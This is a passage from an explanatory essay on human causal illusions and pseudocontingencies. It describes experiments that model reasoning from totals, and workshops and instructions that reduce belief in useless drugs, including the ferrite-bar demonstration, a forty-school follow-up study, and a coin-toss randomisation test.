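| Group A's good acts (of 18) | Group B's good acts (of 6) | ΔP |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | −0.33 |
| 13 | 5 | −0.11 |
| 14 | 4 | +0.11 |
| 15 | 3 | +0.33 |
| 16 | 2 | +0.56 |
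| 17 | 1 | +0.78 |
| 18 | 0 | +1.00 |

Someone who knew only the totals and considered the seven tables equally likely would be right to bet on A, since A is ahead in five of them. Bott and two colleagues turned this reasoning into a Bayesian model that uses only the totals. It reproduced the general pattern of results in most of 43 earlier experimental conditions, including estimates below 50%.

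People often have only the totals. A newspaper reader may learn how common a disease is and how many people eat a certain food, but not how many of those who eat it have the disease. Drawing an inference from the totals is sensible in that situation. In the experiments where each statement named the group, however, participants also had the combinations and apparently made little use of them.

People also differ in how much they rely on this shortcut. Kaan, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability in pseudocontingencies*, studied the belief that unhealthy food tastes better. They modelled each person's belief as a mixture of the real contingency and the pseudocontingency, calculated as

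pseudocontingency = 4 × (share of foods that are healthy − 0.5) × (share that are tasty − 0.5)

The pseudocontingency is positive when most foods are both healthy and tasty or when most are neither, and negative when most are tasty but unhealthy. In two conditions, the researchers chose the foods so that the real contingency had the opposite sign. When they fitted the model to the whole group, the weight on the pseudocontingency was 0.92 in one condition and 0.86 in the other, on a scale where 1 means that people ignore the real contingency completely. When they fitted it to each person separately, the median weight was 0.64 in both.

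For the group with the spotless record, the same formula gives a pseudocontingency of 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = +0.25 in favour of A, while the real contingency is −0.33. With a weight of 0.9, the mixture is +0.19, a clear preference for the wrong group, but with a weight of 0.64 it is +0.04, almost no preference. The individual figures are less certain, since some of the variation in a single person's answers is noise, and they predicted the average beliefs in a second experiment less well than the group figures did. A different model, which gives each of the four cells its own weight, fitted about as well, so these data do not show that people reason from the totals.

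In most of these experiments, participants could not choose what information they saw. Bott and Thorsten Meiser had people learn about two shares before trading them at two times of day. At one of these times, when gains were common, the first share made a gain on 15 of 24 occasions (63%) and the second on 8 of 10 (80%). People who watched a fixed series of results estimated these chances at 55% and 47%, and mostly bought the worse share, which they had seen more often at that time. Others chose which share to look at and how often. When gains were common, most of them came to look more at the better share and then bought it. They also tended to return to a share that had just made a gain, although gains earned them nothing at this stage, and a few who had mostly looked at the worse share bought it.

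## Teaching people to test a cause: what reduces the illusion

Most of the evidence on causal illusions comes from short computer tasks about invented drugs, whereas arthritis patients, for example, form beliefs about their own pain. Teaching people to avoid these illusions is most useful if the people who wrongly judge a useless drug effective in the laboratory are also the ones who believe in useless remedies outside it.

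### Do the same people believe in useless remedies?

Several researchers have linked causal illusions to unfounded beliefs. In a 2015 experiment by Blanco, Barberia and Matute, people who believed in the paranormal exposed themselves to more one-sided evidence than non-believers did, and developed stronger causal illusions. Barberia, Tubau and colleagues found the link only for some kinds of paranormal belief (*A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs*, 2018). Torres and colleagues linked the illusion to belief in pseudoscience in 2020 and 2022. In *The contingency illusion bias as a potential driver of science denial*, Sulik, Ross and McKay report that people prone to seeing contingencies that aren't there were more likely to reject science, even after the researchers allowed for political ideology.

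These correlations could arise in several ways. A person who already trusts alternative remedies may expect any new drug to work, give it to more patients and so see more coincidences of drug and recovery. In that case the belief produces the illusion. A habit of trusting one's first impressions could produce both the belief and the illusion, and so could careless answering.

Researchers can test whether the illusion contributes to the beliefs by weakening it and seeing whether the beliefs weaken too. Barberia and Tubau's team did this with 106 psychology students in Barcelona, 47 of whom had a lesson before the tests and 59 afterwards. At the start of the lesson, students did two simple tasks from which a computer supposedly worked out their personalities. They all received the same vague description, and they rated its accuracy at about 80 out of 100.

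Next, the students tried a puzzle that Peter Wason invented in 1960. They learned that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a rule, and could propose other triplets to find out what it was. People typically guess "numbers rising by two" and try triplets such as 8-10-12, which fit both their guess and the real rule, "rising numbers". They can discover the mistake only by trying a triplet that their guess rules out, such as 1-2-3. The instructor explained that it helps to look for evidence against one's own idea.

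Giving a drug to every patient resembles trying 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24. On average, the students who had taken the lesson gave a useless drug to no more than half of 40 fictitious patients, whereas the others gave it to more than half. Those who had taken the lesson also rated it 0.65 standard deviations lower. The lower ratings seem to have come almost entirely from withholding the drug more often, because the groups' ratings no longer differed reliably once the researchers adjusted for how often each student had given it.

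The lesson hardly changed belief in the paranormal, which averaged 2.26 with the lesson and 2.33 without it on a scale from 1 to 7. Of eight kinds of belief, only belief in foretelling the future was reliably weaker, and it included horoscopes, which the instructor had discussed. This is only weak evidence that the illusion plays no part in such beliefs. Many of the questions concerned things like witchcraft and extraterrestrial life, which people seldom believe in because of a series of cases they have watched. Beliefs that took years to form may also survive a single lesson. But the experiment does not support the idea that weakening the illusion weakens existing beliefs.

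### A piece of metal that makes you stronger

Matute and colleagues compare scientific methods to a measuring tape. People can judge sizes fairly well by eye, but nobody would buy a house on that basis. Similarly, the researchers think people need scientific methods to judge causes when the answer matters. But people seldom see why they need these methods, because they think of bias as something that affects others.

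Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, let teenagers fall for a bogus product before teaching them anything. At a summer camp, an instructor fastened a small bar of ordinary ferrite to each participant's wrist and explained in technical jargon that it stimulated the nervous system. The teenagers solved mazes while wearing it, and heard that earlier users had felt unusually quick. They then tried exercises of strength, balance and flexibility, always first without the bar and then with it, so that practice and warming up improved the second attempt.

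The instructor next asked whether a herb is proven to work if 80% of those who take it feel better, and explained why one must also know how many recover without it. In another example, a fertilized farm in a rainy place grows bigger plants than an unfertilized farm in a dry one, but the difference could be due to the rain. The instructor revealed that the ferrite bar did nothing only after the group had worked out what was wrong with the tests of it. The whole workshop took about 80 minutes.

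Thirty-one participants did the drug task after the workshop and 29 did it before. Each judged two drugs, deciding for each of 40 patients whether to give the drug. One drug was useless, and 75% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. With the other, 75% recovered if they took it and 12.5% if they did not.

| | Rating of the useless drug | Rating of the working drug | Share given the useless drug | Share given the working drug |
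|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the workshop** | 62 | 70 | 75% | 86% |
| **After the workshop** | 31 | 72 | 56% | 66% |

Teenagers who had not taken the workshop rated a working drug only nine points above a worthless one. Among those who had, the gap was 41 points. Including a working drug made it possible to check whether people who have just been tricked become distrustful of everything. If the workshop had lowered every rating by 31 points, the working drug would have fallen from 70 to about 39, but it was rated 72. Its causal power is 0.625/0.875, or 0.71, so both groups rated it about right.

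When a drug works, testing it better means fewer patients recover. With the working drug, the teenagers who had attended the workshop treated about two-thirds of the patients instead of 86%, so they could expect about 21 or 22 recoveries among 40 patients instead of 26 or 27. This was a sensible choice because they had been asked to find out whether the drug worked, but a doctor who already had good evidence would have no reason to make it.

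### Forty schools, and six months later

The summer camp was about technology, so its participants may have been unusually open to the lesson. In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024) ran the workshop in ordinary Spanish schools, using a metal ring instead of the ferrite bar. After the demonstrations, 90% of the students in the main study thought the ring worked at least a little. The comparison group attended a workshop of the same length on another scientific topic, such as space travel, that did not cover experimental method.

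The main study took place in 40 schools, and a pilot in three. Six months later, the researchers retested students from ten of the 40 schools, and also tested 96 students from other classes there who had never attended the workshop. This time the story was about an injection that might make evil aliens harmless. The table's third column gives the chance that a randomly chosen student without the training would rate the useless cause higher than a randomly chosen student with it. A value of 50% would mean that the training made no difference. These figures are calculated from the test statistics that Martínez and colleagues report.

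| Study | Students analysed | Chance that the untrained student gives the higher rating | Use of the useless cause, trained | Use of the useless cause, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 280 | 72% | 52.0% | 67.4% |
| 40 schools | 1,660 | 74% | 52.8% | 65.5% |
| Six months later | 348 | 63% | 60.2% | 65.5% |

For the cause that worked, the corresponding figures were within about five points of 50% in all three studies. So the training made students better at recognizing a useless drug without making them noticeably worse at recognizing a useful one. About half of the effect remained after six months.

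Students' habit of withholding the cause faded faster than their improved judgment. Immediately after the workshop, trained students gave the useless drug to about 13 fewer patients in every hundred than untrained students did. After six months the difference was only five. Trained students seem to have kept some understanding that cases without the cause matter, even when they no longer made much effort to collect them.

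The evidence for long-term effects is weaker than the evidence for immediate ones. In the 40 schools, the researchers assigned whole classes because pandemic rules kept classes apart, but analysed the students as if each had been assigned separately. Classmates tend to resemble each other, so this analysis overstates the certainty of the results. The main effect was large enough that this matters little. Six months later, however, there was only weak evidence that training had lowered ratings of the useless injection more than ratings of the working one. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 25, and more often if the analysis accounted for the classes.

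The new task also closely resembled the earlier one, apart from its story. Students again chose whether to apply a cause, saw whether a result followed and gave a rating from 0 to 100, with the same probabilities as before. Most of them had practised this in the earlier study. The lesson evidently carried over from a story about medicine to one about aliens, but nobody has yet shown that it carries over to a patient deciding whether to keep buying a remedy.

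### Shorter lessons

Julie Chow and three co-authors tested whether written instructions could work without the instructor and class that a workshop needs. In *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, some participants read a short explanation of clinical trials, including that equal recovery rates with and without a drug suggest that the drug has no effect. This nearly told them the answer. In a longer version, participants also assessed three claims by a drug company and learned why each was or was not justified.

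In the first two experiments, 503 people chose which of 40 patients to treat with a useless drug. Taking both versions together, the instructions lowered the drug's rating by about 7 points on a scale from −100 to +100. About half of this drop came from people treating fewer patients, and the rest could have been due to chance. In the third experiment, 382 students watched a fixed series of patients, and neither version had a clear effect.

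The instructions helped more in the fourth experiment, in which 386 people made one decision about how many patients to treat and then saw the totals. The longer version lowered ratings by about 11 points and the shorter one by about 8, although people treated about as many patients as before. People could apply the rule directly to the totals, whereas those who saw one patient at a time first had to keep track of both recovery rates. Even with totals, the illusion remained reliably above zero whenever recovery was common.

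The figures don't support the suggestion by Chow's team that such reminders work as well as more extensive training. The 2013 workshop lowered ratings by 31 points on a scale half as long as the one Chow's team used. The comparison is rough because the samples and tasks differed, but the gap is wide. The team also tested people only minutes after they had read the instructions.

Another approach is to show people the outcome's base rate before introducing the possible cause. In a 2019 experiment by Blanco and Matute, participants first saw an outcome happen often with no possible cause present. Their later illusion that a useless cause worked was weaker, but it did not disappear. This fits Jenkins and Ward's conjecture that people assume nothing happens by itself, since the preliminary cases show them that outcomes can occur that way.

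### Motivation or information?

Workshops give people both a method for finding the right answer and a reason to care about it. In *Reducing the causal illusion*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) tried to separate the method from the motivation. Participants treated 30 patients, and the recovery rate was 70% with or without the drug. Half of the participants had a generous budget for the drug and half had a tight one, though even the tight budget was enough to give it to every patient.

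In two experiments with 399 people in total, some participants could earn up to £2 for an accurate rating, on top of £1 for taking part. They lost two pence for each point between their rating and zero, so a rating of 60 earned an extra 80 pence. In the first experiment, they learned of the reward just before giving the rating. In the second, they knew about it from the start, and all participants knew in advance what the question would be.

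The data favored the monetary reward having no effect on ratings over its having one, by a factor of 6.4 in the first experiment and 4.8 in the second. This is unsurprising in the first experiment for people who had treated nearly every patient, because they had seen few untreated patients and trying harder at the end could not change that. In the second, people could have planned ahead, but there was no clear sign that they gave the drug less often. Tang had found that money briefly improved nondepressed students' judgments, so the evidence on rewards is mixed.

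The payment rule also tests whether people give positive ratings merely to hedge. Each point of error reduced the payment by the same amount, so participants who thought the drug probably did nothing would earn most, on average, by answering exactly zero. If many people had held that view but chosen 20 or 30 to be safe, the reward should have lowered their ratings. It didn't, which suggests that most participants thought the drug worked, provided they understood the rule.

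The third experiment, with another 200 people, offered no reward. Half of the participants read that their task was to find out whether the drug worked, that people often make mistakes about this, and that they should compare recovery with and without the drug. Unlike Matute in 1996, the researchers did not tell them to act on about half of the trials. These participants gave the drug less often and rated it less effective than the other half, who were trying to cure as many patients as possible.

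Vinas and colleagues conclude that the instructions helped only people with a generous budget, who were more prone to the illusion. The effect was statistically reliable only in that group, but it did not differ reliably between the two groups, so the instructions may well have helped both. The researchers also acknowledge that the experiment does not cleanly separate the effects of information from those of motivation, because the instructions changed the participants' goal as well as telling them what to compare.

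### Other causes, and the toss of a coin

A person who knows of another reason for a recovery has less reason to credit the drug. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* (Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia, 2025) describes two earlier experiments that used this idea. Vadillo and colleagues had people try to stop flashes on a screen with a joystick that did nothing. All the participants learned that the flashes would stop at once whenever asterisks appeared, but only half ever saw asterisks, and they gave the joystick less credit. In the other experiment, by MacFarlane and colleagues, participants offered less money for a multivitamin if they had seen how often people did well with and without it and had read that modern diets supply enough vitamins. The comparison group had only general information about the product, so either addition could explain the lower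 offers.

Barreiro and colleagues tested a more general instruction. Participants in the usual experiments do not learn why some patients received the drug. If they assume that doctors gave it to the sickest patients, they can reasonably conclude that it works even though treated and untreated patients recover at the same rate.

Tossing a coin for each patient removes that argument. It makes other causes of recovery, such as a strong immune system, about equally common in the two groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. The untreated patients then show what would have happened to the treated ones. If 75% of them recover, a drug with a causal power of 0.5 should raise the rate to

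0.5 + 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875

or 21 patients out of 24. If only 18 of the 24 treated patients recover, as in this experiment, that is evidence against such a drug.

Each of the two experiments had 260 participants, who saw 48 patients with headaches, half of whom received a drug. One group saw a coin land before each patient and read that it decided whether the patient received the drug. The other group saw the same patients without the coin. In the first experiment, average ratings were 54.5 with the coin and 52.5 without it. In the second, the researchers also explained why scientists assign patients at random, and let people continue only if they could then pick out the purpose of doing so. Average ratings were 50.5 with the coin and 48.0 without it. In each experiment, the data were about six times more probable if the instruction made no difference than if it did.

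Excluding people who failed the question strengthens the second result. Twenty-six people given the coin instruction failed the question and had to stop, while the other group had no such test. The people who remained in the coin group were therefore probably more attentive, which should have lowered their ratings if it had any effect.

Participants also explained why the treated patients had recovered. Nearly nine in ten had attributed the untreated patients' recovery to the natural course of the illness.

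| Why the treated patients recovered | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The drug alone | 16% | 17% |
| The same reason as the untreated patients | 24% | 32% |
| Both | 58% | 50% |
| Had not thought about it | 2% | 2% |

The coin made no reliable difference to these answers either. People who chose "the same reason" gave the drug much lower ratings than other people did. People who answer "both" accept that some treated patients would have recovered anyway, but they go wrong by not working out how many. Of the 24 untreated patients, 18 recovered. If the groups are alike, about 18 of the 24 treated patients would also have recovered without the drug, which is as many as did recover.

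Random assignment makes the comparison between the two recovery rates fair, but it can't help a person who never makes the comparison. Someone who answers 75 because 18 of 24 treated patients got better has used no information about the other group, so how patients were assigned makes no difference to their answer. When asked how much each recovery rate mattered, participants rated the one for treated patients only about four or five points higher out of 100. They knew, at least when asked, that both rates matter, but they still did not combine them.

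These results weaken the defence that people see an effect because they reasonably assume that the two groups differ. If that assumption had produced the illusion, using a coin toss to rule out a difference should have reduced the illusion. Some participants may instead have thought that a strong immune system helps the drug to work, which a coin toss doesn't rule out. But the drug would still have raised the recovery rate if it had cured people who would not otherwise have recovered.

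### More accurate or only more sceptical?

A person who answers "no effect" to everything never has a causal illusion. Only the 2013 workshop and its successors in the schools included a drug that worked. Chow's team, Vinas and colleagues and the Barcelona lesson used only useless drugs, so the lower ratings they obtained could reflect either better judgment or general doubt. People in some of these experiments also tested the drug more evenly, which favours better judgment, since a person who merely doubts the drug has no particular reason to test it more evenly.

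The tests with a working drug were easy too, because recovery rose from 12.5% to 75%, which even a very doubtful person would notice. Training might make people demand more evidence before they accept a cause. That would hardly affect their judgment of so powerful a drug, but it could lead them to dismiss one that raised recovery from 60% to 75%. Researchers could check by including such a drug and showing people enough patients to detect its effect.

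The Barcelona lesson gives a small example of the risk. The instructor discussed the supposed link between joint pain and humidity as one of several questionable beliefs. A year later, Dixon and colleagues found a weak link between the two.
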